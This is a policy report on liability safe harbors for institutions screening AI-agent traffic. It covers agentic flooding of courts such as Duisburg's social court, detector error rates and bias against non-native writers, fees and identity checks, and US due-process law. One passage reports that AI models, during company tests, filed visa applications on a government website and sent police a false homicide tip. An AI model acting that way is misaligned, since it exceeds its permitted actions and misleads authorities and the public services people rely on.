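# Liability safe harbors for institutions that screen AI agent traffic

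## What would a safe harbor for screening AI agents do?

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from a specified liability as long as that party meets stated conditions. The best-known internet example is in US copyright law, which shields a website from damages over infringing files its users upload if, among other conditions, the site takes a file down once the copyright holder complains. A safe harbor for screening would offer similar protection to courts, public agencies, journals, employers and online platforms, which now receive large volumes of material that AI agents wrote or sent. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can act with some autonomy and use tools, for instance to draft a claim or fill in a web form. Screening means any step that blocks, delays, downgrades or discards a submission before anyone considers it on its merits. Institutions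 that screen will make mistakes, and some of the people they turn away have a right to be heard. The safe harbor would limit what those people can claim from an institution, provided it meets conditions that keep mistakes few and correctable.

### A court in Duisburg

The social court in Duisburg, Germany, hears disputes over state benefits for a district of about 2.3 million people. In 2025 it received 1,080 applications for urgent interim orders, up from 705 the year before. The court's president wrote in its annual press report, Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), that much suggests claimants' use of AI caused most of the 53% increase. Many applicants had no lawyer and used free chatbots because of a language barrier or because few lawyers specialise in social law. Their letters were often so long that the core legal issue was hard to find, and judges regularly came across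 rulings that do not exist.

Total filings at Duisburg rose 13.4%, to 10,850, which is still fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2021, and the average ordinary case took less time than in 2024. The pressure comes from urgent applications, which mostly concern subsistence benefits. The court decides them in under two months on average, compared with more than thirteen for an ordinary claim. These are also the cases in which wrongly discarding a letter would do harm fastest. The court wants efficient solutions that do not restrict access to justice.

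The German judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung writes in *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) that chatbots can help people who struggle to describe their circumstances, but also give harmful advice, such as telling someone to seek an urgent court order before applying to the job center. Judges must still examine AI-written arguments carefully, so everyone may wait longer for a decision.

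### How widespread the surges are

The Duisburg case was an example of agentic flooding. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define this as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service receiving them. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary consumer chatbots, since most can now search the web.

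To find cases, they had a language model with web search propose services in 12 countries and 13 fields of government, from tax to public consultations, which produced 2,288 candidates. To be included, a case needed a specific, plausible way for AI to make submitting easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a statement by officials or a reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. A human reviewer checked each case. The final dataset has 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of them, officials themselves attributed the change to AI. Courts and legal services formed the largest group, with 19 cases.

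In 87% of the cases, as in Duisburg, a language model wrote legally sophisticated text with little effort, and in almost every case a person did the rest by hand. The number of requests grew in 60% of the cases and their complexity in 90%, with both happening in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The growth in complexity matters for filter design because a cap on the number of requests per person doesn't stop a single enormous one.

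The dataset cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, or how common flooding is. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, had yearly volumes for just 25 of them, and found that some of the rises began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They probably also missed surges that nobody traced to AI, since a web form completed by a machine can look exactly like one completed by a person. One of their headline figures is a 55% rise in "caseload" at some German social courts, but the judges' association gives 55% as the rise in urgent proceedings across North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Duisburg. Ordinary claims in the state rose 9.3% in 2025, to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's official series, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

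Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, but agents have since done so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that models from the AI company Anthropic filed 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website during the company's tests, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. One of its models also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No real person was applying for those visas, and a developer's test that went wrong is weak evidence of what the public does. Still, institutions can no longer assume that a person submitted the forms they receive.

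Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the cases, usually with small steps such as issuing guidance on using AI. In a quarter of all cases they adopted their own AI tools, for example to analyse public comments in bulk. In 17% they added a friction measure, such as a fee, identity check, rate limit or in-person step, that makes submitting harder. Japanese authorities blocked comments by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Friction measures are quick to introduce and need little new infrastructure, so Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible that governments will use them by default. These measures also deter poorer and less digitally literate people most.

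Private institutions have reacted similarly. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI, and later reopened with a method for telling AI submissions from human ones. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* describes similar floods at newspapers, academic journals, courts and employers, all of which had relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they received.

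### How a safe harbor works

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses software to discard applications that look machine-made. A woman applies for housing benefit through an AI agent, hears nothing, and loses three months of payments.

A safe harbor has a purpose only if the office could otherwise face a legal claim. Under the ordinary law of her country, the woman may be able to sue the office for the lost money or ask a court to make it consider her application.

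The safe harbor then removes part of that liability, and its drafters have to say which part. It could bar claims for money but still let a court order the office to reopen the file, or it could bar both damages and such orders. The order may well matter more than damages to someone who needs the benefit.

In return, the office must meet conditions. Suppose it must notify every applicant it turns away and have a staff member review the decision within ten days if the applicant objects. In a lawsuit, the office would normally have to show that it did both, because it is the party claiming protection.

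Suppose the office never sent the notice. It loses its protection, and ordinary law applies again. The woman must still prove whatever the ordinary claim requires, and the office may have other defenses. The drafter also has to decide how much protection a single lapse should forfeit. If the office loses protection only in her case, it may treat lapses as a minor expense. If it loses protection for everyone it screened that year, it has a strong reason to comply, but a small office might decide that the scheme is not worth joining.

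Immunity, unlike a safe harbor, protects from liability with few or no conditions, so the woman's lawsuit would fail however carelessly the office had behaved. A safe harbor protects an institution only if it meets certain conditions, and the institution has a reason to meet them only if it could otherwise be held liable. A safe harbor would therefore not change the conduct of an office that nobody can successfully sue.

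### Protecting what comes in and what stays out

A safe harbor for screening would protect an institution from complaints by people whose submissions it blocked. Most of copyright's safe harbor instead protects a website from rights holders' complaints about files it hosts, as long as the site removes those files. A smaller provision protects sites that take material down in good faith.

An overloaded court or agency already has a reason to refuse submissions, since each refusal leaves it one fewer to read. A video site has the opposite incentive, because it earns money from what its users upload, and the law gives it a reason to remove files. The prospect of a lawsuit discourages a court or agency from refusing submissions, and a safe harbor weakens that deterrent. The safe harbor's conditions therefore have to make up for the lost deterrence.

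The injured party is also harder to identify. A film studio can search the web for copies of its film, but a person whose application a filter discarded may never learn that this happened, and so will not complain.

There is still a reasonable case for giving institutions some protection. Schmitz and colleagues point out that several possible responses to flooding, such as raising fees and closing digital or free-text channels, are illegal or of unclear legality in some jurisdictions, and that this uncertainty may keep governments from preparing. A safe harbor could settle in advance which responses are legal and steer institutions toward the gentler ones. But it might also reduce the legal risk of refusal, which is already the quickest option. Which effect is stronger depends almost entirely on the conditions attached to the protection.

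### Three kinds of wrongful exclusion

Wrongful exclusion means screening out a submission that was entitled to consideration under the law or the institution's own rules. It happens in three ways, which call for different remedies.

If a detector mislabels a person's own writing as AI-written, an institution can wrongly discard it. The risk is serious because detectors are sensitive to their settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that, depending on its settings, a single detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 court complaints from Santa Clara County, California, as AI-written.

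An institution can also wrongly refuse an entitled person for using an agent, even when its detector is right about the text. The Duisburg claimant who writes through a chatbot because her German is poor has the same right to a decision as one who can afford a lawyer. *Government's alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025), published by Japan's anti-nuclear Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, makes the equivalent argument about public consultations. It says that AI drafts a comment on the writer's instructions, so the comment expresses that person's opinion. The argument is stronger where a person gave real instructions than where one campaigner generated a thousand letters under other people's names. It also doesn't apply to every institution. A magazine that asks for stories by human authors wrongs nobody by declining a machine's story, because its rules never entitled that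 story to a reading.

Finally, an institution can refuse a valid submission without reviewing its content because the sender submitted too many documents, wrote one that was too long, or used a blocked address. CNIC noted that the Japanese consultation website caps comments at 6,000 characters although the documents under discussion can run to hundreds of pages, so a person with a detailed objection may have to submit several times. A rule against repeat submissions would then block her for complying with the length limit. Blocking by IP address can also exclude valid submissions, since people in a household or library may share one address.

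A perfect AI detector would only stop institutions from mistaking humans for machines. The claimant who used a chatbot would be worse off, because a perfect detector would catch all her letters, while an unreliable one lets some through. It would make no difference to the person who submitted too many pages, because nobody was asking who wrote them. A detector can only help establish who wrote something, but the right to be heard usually depends on who is asking, for what, and whether that person is abusing the procedure. British freedom of information practice already works this way. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that the regulator's guidance on vexatious requests considers a request's burden, motive and value, not how the requester produced it.

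Courts can also act on conduct. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing on his own behalf in his case after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. Such an order binds one person in one case and leaves everyone else who drafts with AI free to file. It is also slow, because a court has to notice the abuse and rule on it. No court could do this for thousands of litigants at a time, which makes automated screening tempting. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) quotes the warning in its title from a British Columbia appeal judge, Susan Griffin, who also said that AI has introduced access to justice issues.

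### Designing by analogy

Schmitz and colleagues map government responses into two branches, suppressing demand and increasing capacity. Neither branch contains a rule that protects an institution from liability for screening if it meets stated conditions. The closest they come is a recommendation that governments commission legal reviews of which measures current law permits. Since this work offers no model, a drafter has to borrow from rules that lawmakers wrote for other kinds of traffic.

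Copyright's notice and takedown system offers the longest experience with conditions, complaints and appeals, but it developed around material that a host had already let in. American rules on spam and robocalls are a closer match in one respect, because they protect companies that filter. But unlike a sales caller, who has no right to an answer, the woman applying for housing benefit is entitled to a decision, so a filter that would be reasonable for her telephone could be unlawful at the benefits office.

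## How do institutions screen submissions, and whom do they wrongly turn away?

To screen applications, the benefits office in the earlier example could run each letter through an AI-text detector, cap the number of applications per person, charge a fee or demand proof of identity. It could also block certain network addresses and browsers, admit only AI agents that identify themselves cryptographically, or have its own AI sort the applications. Each method relies on something easier to observe than entitlement to housing benefit, such as writing style or ability to pay, so it wrongly turns away entitled people who fail that test.

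### How often AI-text detectors err

A detector gives each text a score, and the institution treats anything above a chosen threshold as AI-written. Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how predictable the words are to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Either type can mislabel a person's own words as AI-written, and a correct label can still exclude an entitled person who used a chatbot. A higher threshold protects more human writers but lets more AI text through.

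Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and a free one based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold in the middle of the scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and the free detector 95%. Depending on which AI model wrote them, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI passages and Originality.ai missed 2.7% to 37%.

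Short texts were harder to classify. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of human-written Amazon reviews as AI-generated, even with a threshold tuned to reviews. The reviews averaged about 80 words, and many answers on official web forms are no longer than that.

The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test with newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three AI models each received samples of an author's work and wrote new pieces in the same style, then wrote pieces on the same topics from a plain prompt of a few words.

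| Share of passages misjudged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text imitating an author missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were passages of fiction. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, and each detector missed about a quarter or more of them.

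Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, which would wrongly flag 60 of every 10,000 people who wrote their own applications. The samples also contain nothing like a letter to a benefits office. Epoch AI's authors are accomplished writers, and half of Jabarian and Imas's human passages come from novels.

Detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple Czech detector on published news, fiction and non-fiction. It was right 99% of the time on similar texts, but it flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as AI-generated. An institution should therefore test a detector on its own old submissions before relying on a published error rate.

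The leading products also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled human and half AI. GPTZero's label differed on 118 of them, and in 108 of those cases GPTZero labeled the article human and Pangram labeled it AI. Whether an institution reads a submission can therefore depend on which vendor it chose.

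### Non-native writers and other groups

The best-known evidence of unfairness is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on two sets of student essays. As Al Ali and colleagues recount, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign applicants, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth graders. All seven flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays.

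Liang's explanation was that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which gives their writing lower perplexity. In a test reported in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. A student who wrote her own essay could therefore have lowered her risk of a false accusation by having AI enrich its vocabulary.

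Newer detectors do better, though not uniformly. Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays, and it flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL set and none of the American set. In Czech it flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native children, a difference that could be due to chance. The non-native Czech writing was less predictable than the native writing, probably because it had more grammatical mistakes. Detector bias may therefore vary by language, and a finding about English is weak evidence about submissions to a German social court.

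Pangram claims that its detector flags 0.02% of longer texts by people writing English as a second language, compared with 1.4% for its competitor Turnitin. It also reports no false positives on Liang's TOEFL essays, but that result is weak evidence because the essays have been public since 2023 and developers could have trained on them.

More convincing evidence comes from real applications. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. They found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But they counted only verdicts GPTZero gave with high confidence, and applicants to a competitive graduate program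 probably write better English than many benefit claimants.

The same research shows why a fair detector can still affect groups unequally. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. If immigrants who claim benefits also rely more on AI, an office that refused every AI-written letter would turn away a disproportionate number of them, even if its detector made no mistakes.

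The risk is much greater if a small journal or local agency chooses a free detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts by non-native English speakers. A company that employs one of the researchers had edited the manuscripts by hand. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%. An author who pays for an editor therefore can't know whether the editing will help or hurt her chances.

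Other groups may face higher error rates. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, the detector is old, and the researchers could only infer from the forum who was autistic. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) compared GPTZero and two other tools on scholarly abstracts, some of which AI had polished. The errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines.

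### Texts that people and AI write together

Most of these tests classify texts as either human or AI, but many submissions are a mixture. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after light AI editing, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. People who write in their own language and use AI to translate into English face an additional risk of being flagged.

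Detection also becomes less reliable when someone alters AI-written text, though Jabarian and Imas found that the drop varied greatly between products. Together, these findings suggest that a filter can flag an honest applicant who had a chatbot tidy her letter and miss a bulk sender who disguised his.

### Choosing an acceptable error rate first

Each detector has its own scoring scale, so a score of 0.8 from one product doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions start with a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will tolerate. Suppose the benefits office chooses 0.5%. It runs each detector on texts known to be written by people and raises the threshold until the detector flags no more than 0.5% of them. It then picks the detector that misses the least AI text at its threshold.

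In Jabarian and Imas's sample, Pangram missed about 1% of the text from most models, even with a cap of 0.01% on human passages wrongly flagged as AI. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under that cap but much better under a 1% cap. However, the sample's 1,992 human passages are too few to verify a 0.01% cap, because a single error among them is a rate of 0.05%. An office that promises at most one error in 10,000 needs tens of thousands of human texts to check that rate.

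A policy cap on the false positive rate makes the institution state how many false accusations it accepts, rather than leave that to a vendor's default setting. But the cap covers only errors against people who wrote their own text. Suppose half of all entitled applicants draft their letters with a chatbot, and the office refuses every letter that a flawless detector flags. The false positive rate is zero, but the false exclusion rate, the share of entitled submissions that screening turns away, is 50%. An institution that must consider AI-assisted submissions should therefore cap its false exclusion rate.

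### How many exclusions are mistakes?

Even a low false exclusion rate can mean that a large share of the excluded submissions were valid, if few submissions are junk. Suppose an institution receives 10,000 submissions, of which 100 are junk, and its filter catches 95% of the junk and wrongly excludes 1% of everything else. The filter would exclude 95 junk submissions and 99 valid ones.

| | 1,000 are junk | 100 are junk |
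|---|---|---|
| Junk excluded | 950 | 95 |
| Valid submissions excluded | 90 | 99 |
| Total excluded | 1,040 | 194 |
| Share of exclusions that are wrong | 8.7% | 51% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns, but when junk is rare, there is little of it to catch and there are more valid submissions to reject by mistake. An institution that installs a filter during a flood of junk and leaves it running afterwards may end up excluding more valid submissions than junk.

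Cutting the error rate helps a great deal. If the filter wrongly excludes only 0.1% of valid submissions, about 10 of 105 exclusions are wrong in the case with 100 junk submissions. But an institution cannot work out what share of its exclusions are mistakes from a vendor's accuracy figure alone, because that share also depends on the mix of valid and junk submissions it receives. To find out, staff have to read a random sample of what the filter excluded.

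The overall error rate can also be low while one group fares much worse. In the case with 1,000 junk submissions, suppose that a tenth of all submissions come from people writing in a second language, with the same proportion of junk. The filter wrongly excludes 5% of their valid submissions, or 45 out of 900. If it makes another 45 mistakes among the remaining 8,100 valid submissions, the overall rate is still 1%, and the institution meets a 1% cap. But half of the mistakes affect the group that sends a tenth of the submissions. Nearly a third of the exclusions in that group are wrong, compared with 5% among everyone else.

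### Rate limits, fees and identity checks

Institutions can use friction measures without judging who wrote a text. These measures exclude valid submissions before anyone reads them, or stop people from sending them, so they affect people who write their own letters as well as people who use AI.

A rate limit caps how many submissions can come from one person or account. It can wrongly turn away someone with several genuine claims, or an advice charity that files for many clients. It works only if the institution can tell people apart, because otherwise a determined sender can open more accounts.

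Fees screen applicants by their willingness and ability to pay, so a fee that discourages a poor applicant with a strong claim may barely affect a company that files thousands of claims and keeps a share of each payout. Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications. After objections to official property valuations surged, the Netherlands took a narrower approach and stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of requests. This made bulk filing less profitable without charging homeowners.

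An identity check establishes whether a submission belongs to an identifiable person. It makes rate limits enforceable, and Schmitz and colleagues recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services. It can also save honest applicants effort, because the office can fill in what it already knows about them. But a check can turn away people without the right documents or a suitable phone, and it deters those with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting her employer. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity system, but the quality of these systems varies widely. A login that accepts only the person herself also shuts out delegated agents, meaning AI agents that act for an identifiable person within limits she has set.

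Schmitz and colleagues say that friction mostly deters poorer, less digitally literate and otherwise vulnerable people. They base this on earlier research into public administration, and didn't measure who stayed away in their 84 cases. The earlier research divides the burden of dealing with an office into learning the rules, doing the paperwork and coping with the stress. A new fee or login adds to the paperwork burden and perhaps the stress, which is hardest on people with little money, time or confidence.

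Evidence also comes from services that became easier to use. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Online registration consistently increases the number of people who register to vote. Presumably, many of the additional users were already entitled to report a pothole or register, but the effort had put them off.

Governments sometimes depend on administrative burdens to hold down benefit claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, and some governments knowingly tolerate or maintain such burdens. An office that adds hurdles during a flood of submissions may therefore have little financial reason to remove them later.

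### Blocking addresses and recognising agents

Some institutions block connections by network address, which indicates where a connection comes from, or by browser signature, which indicates what software made it. A browser signature is the combination of technical details, such as version, language and screen size, that a browser reveals to a website. Blocking by either method can exclude people who share a blocked connection, or whose privacy tools or assistive software make their browser look unusual. But most of those excluded are people who are entitled to submit and send an agent to do it, because they are the intended targets.

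Such blocks are also becoming less effective at stopping machines. Schmitz and colleagues point out that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines, no longer do so reliably. An agent that operates the ordinary browser on a person's own computer has the same address as that person and much the same signature, so the office could not block the agent without blocking the person too.

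With cryptographic agent identification, agents identify themselves to websites. The company that runs an agent signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the request came from the holder of that key and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It doesn't prove that an applicant authorised the request, unless it comes with a separate credential from her, and it doesn't show whether her claim is sound.

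If the office admits only signed agents from a list of recognised companies, it wrongly refuses entitled people who use other software. They might use a small provider or run a free model on their own computer for privacy. How often this happens depends on who keeps the list and how hard it is to join, and better detection technology would not reduce it.

### Sorting by AI and by suspicious staff

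Institutions can use their own AI to sort submissions by topic, urgency or apparent merit. Schmitz and colleagues report that Brazilian authorities use AI to detect fake medical certificates. Such a tool measures how closely a submission matches its instructions or training examples for what is important or genuine. It can lead to any of the three kinds of wrongful exclusion, depending on whether it penalises suspected AI writing, the use of an agent, or features such as length. People with unusual circumstances, or an unusual way of describing them, are most at risk.

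Isley and colleagues had a language model grade admissions essays for research and tuned its scores to match ratings by five admissions officers. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' ratings, so they account for about half of the variation in those ratings. That is good enough to track the average quality of essays over the years, but it leaves a lot of room for error in deciding which applications nobody reads.

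Institutions that avoid AI tools still do this kind of screening, because staff form their own suspicions. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied had never run a detector on its applications. When asked which essays were AI-written, its officers did better than chance but far worse than commercial detectors. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. GPTZero judged about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written to be human.

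The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essay's quality and whether GPTZero flagged it as AI-written. In actual admissions, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of that. An applicant who wrote her own essay but sounded like a chatbot would probably lose marks too, and if she were rejected, the letter wouldn't tell her that her essay had been suspected.

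### Recent practice at a conference, journals and research funders

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) has described its screening in unusual detail. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the text substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The chairs ran the AI-text detector Pangram on all 969 submissions. They rejected 178 (18.4%) without review and normally without appeal, and said they would reject another 123 (12.7%) unless the authors proved that they had complied.

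A paper's score was the share of its passages that Pangram flagged as AI-written. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more. The chairs switched to passages of about 100 words to avoid flagging a long passage for a few AI-written sentences, and the figure fell to 12.7%. As a check, they ran the detector on 159 papers that a similar conference had accepted in 2022, and all scored below 50%.

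They rejected 77 papers solely for scoring at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had something else against them, such as an author who had submitted several papers as sole author or a co-author with another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or left the declaration blank. The 123 papers whose authors could respond scored between 80% and 90% and had nothing else against them.

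Audits put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, so if that rate holds for whole papers, only about one of the 969 papers would be a purely human text wrongly flagged. AI-assisted writing was common in this track, so false flags are unlikely to outnumber correct ones, as they can when the target is rare. Compliant authors who used AI for copy-editing are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. The chairs tested permitted uses on ten passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports a rate of 64% to 80% for lightly edited abstracts, which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' result, and ten passages are too few to settle the matter.

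The burden of proof was on the authors. Those who could respond had 13 days from the announcement to provide an online version history showing the paper before and after its AI edits, with an analysis of the changes. NeurIPS said it might accept equivalent evidence. An author who wrote the whole paper herself on her own computer would have needed that exception, because she had no AI edits to show and perhaps no version history.

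At journals, editors do much of the screening by hand. Josh Dahl, who runs the manuscript submission platform ScholarOne, reported that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The increase was 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter, which often have part-time editors and little administrative support. Rejections without peer review grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions grew by 43%. The figures don't measure how many of the rejected papers deserved a review, or how much of the growth AI caused.

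Research funders have seen a similar rise. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports that Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon of University College London found that applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025. Rees argues that funders cannot enforce bans on AI and that detection produces a huge number of false positives. The claim about false positives is true of some free detectors but conflicts with the results for the best commercial ones. His stronger point is that writing quality no longer separates excellent ideas from ordinary ones when every proposal is well written, and even a perfect detector wouldn't help funders choose between them.

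Rees would give more weight to what AI cannot simulate, such as a researcher's track record, adjusted for career stage. This would reduce the reward for sending in many polished proposals. It would also make it harder for a newcomer with a good idea to get funding, even if she wrote the proposal herself.

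## What can an institution be sued for today when it turns an AI agent away?

An AI agent has no legal rights of its own in the United States or the European Union, so a person or company behind it has to bring any lawsuit over its being blocked. Usually that would be the submitter, such as the woman whose housing application the benefits office discarded. Her chances depend mainly on whether the law required the institution to consider her submission. Public bodies often have that duty but private ones seldom do, although specific statutes apply to employers, lenders and banks. Some institutions rarely owe damages, even though a court can order them to reopen a file.

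### Public bodies in the United States

When a federal agency proposes a regulation, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires it to let interested people comment in writing and to consider the relevant material they send. The Supreme Court confirmed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015) that the agency must also respond to significant comments. An agency that deleted every AI-written comment would risk having a court set the regulation aside under section 706, because the duty depends on what a comment contains and has no exception for machine drafting. But courts overlook harmless errors, so the challenger would have to show that the filter removed a point of substance that the agency never addressed. The agency can safely group thousands of identical letters and answer them once.

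An applicant for benefits has a stronger claim. The US Constitution bars the government from taking property without due process, meaning fair procedure, and Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) extended that protection to people who already receive welfare. The Supreme Court has not settled whether it also covers applicants, though several federal appeals courts have held that it does. Courts decide how much procedure someone is due under Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. A filter's false exclusion rate is direct evidence of the risk of error. Notice and a second look by staff cost little, so an office would struggle to justify leaving them out.

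The closest precedent for a discarded submission is Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co. (1982). An Illinois agency mistakenly scheduled a meeting on a fired worker's discrimination complaint for five days after the legal deadline, and the state's highest court held that his claim had lapsed. The US Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated due process by destroying his claim through its own procedure. A filter that hides an application until a deadline has passed has much the same effect.

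Benefit statutes add further duties. Section 1396a of title 42 of the US Code requires states to let anyone apply for Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, and to offer a hearing to anyone whose claim they deny or fail to act on promptly. Federal regulations also require states to take Medicaid applications online, by phone, by mail and in person, so a state could not respond to a flood of agent traffic by closing its website. However, individuals may find these statutes hard to enforce. In Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic (2025), the Supreme Court refused to let a patient and a clinic sue over another provision of section 1396a.

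Money is harder to win than an order to reopen the file. Under the APA, courts can issue orders against federal agencies but cannot award damages. In Schweiker v. Chilicky (1988), the Supreme Court refused damages to people whose disability benefits officials had wrongly cut off. In Edelman v. Jordan (1974), it held that federal courts cannot make a state pay benefits that it withheld by processing applications too slowly, though they can order it to meet the time limits in future. If the woman had applied to a state agency, a federal judge could make it consider her application but could not award benefits for the three lost months. She would have to seek those through the state's own appeals. Cities and local housing authorities have less protection and can owe damages when their own policy violates the Constitution.

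Courts have a strict duty to accept filings and very little exposure to damages. Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids a clerk to refuse a filing solely because its form breaks the rules. Judges can still dismiss hopeless cases after reading them. Under section 1915 of title 28, they must dismiss a case at any stage if the litigant has a fee waiver and the claim is frivolous. They can also restrict people who abuse the process, although Schmitz and colleagues point out that such litigants may be entitled to file each claim individually, even if the claims together overwhelm a court. In De Long v. Hennessey (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required courts imposing such restrictions to give the litigant notice and a chance to object, document the abuse, and make the order no broader than the problem.

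A detector that rejected filings on arrival would skip all these steps. The people most likely to be harmed are those without lawyers, whose share of federal cases has risen sharply since 2022, according to research by Shah and Levy that Schmitz and colleagues cite. They could rarely sue for damages, because judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts and clerks have the same immunity for many of their own acts. They would have to appeal or ask a higher court for an order.

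Fees can be lawful even when some people can't afford them. In Ortwein v. Schwab (1973), the Supreme Court upheld a $25 fee for appealing a cut in welfare payments, though in Boddie v. Connecticut (1971) it had struck down court fees that kept poor people from getting divorced.

The First Amendment right to petition the government adds little basis for a suit, because the Supreme Court held in Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984) that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond. A government office that discarded messages because of their political viewpoint would still violate the First Amendment.

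Disability law offers more to someone who depends on an agent. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local bodies, including state courts. Its regulations require reasonable changes to rules that exclude disabled people, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. A man who cannot use a keyboard and fills in forms through an agent could ask an office to exempt him from its block. The office might reply that he can apply by phone, and the dispute would then depend on whether the phone line serves him equally well. States can owe damages even when the excluding body is a court. Tennessee v. Lane (2004), brought by a man who had crawled up two flights of stairs to a courtroom, upheld Congress's power to allow such suits.

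### Private institutions in the United States

Nobody has a general right to the attention of a private website or journal. Its terms usually reserve the right to refuse anyone, so a contract claim needs something more, such as a fee paid for a review that never took place. Consumer protection law mainly punishes broken promises. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and most states let consumers sue under similar laws. A company would be at risk if it promised that a person reads every complaint and then let software delete some, but it would face little risk if it had announced the filter.

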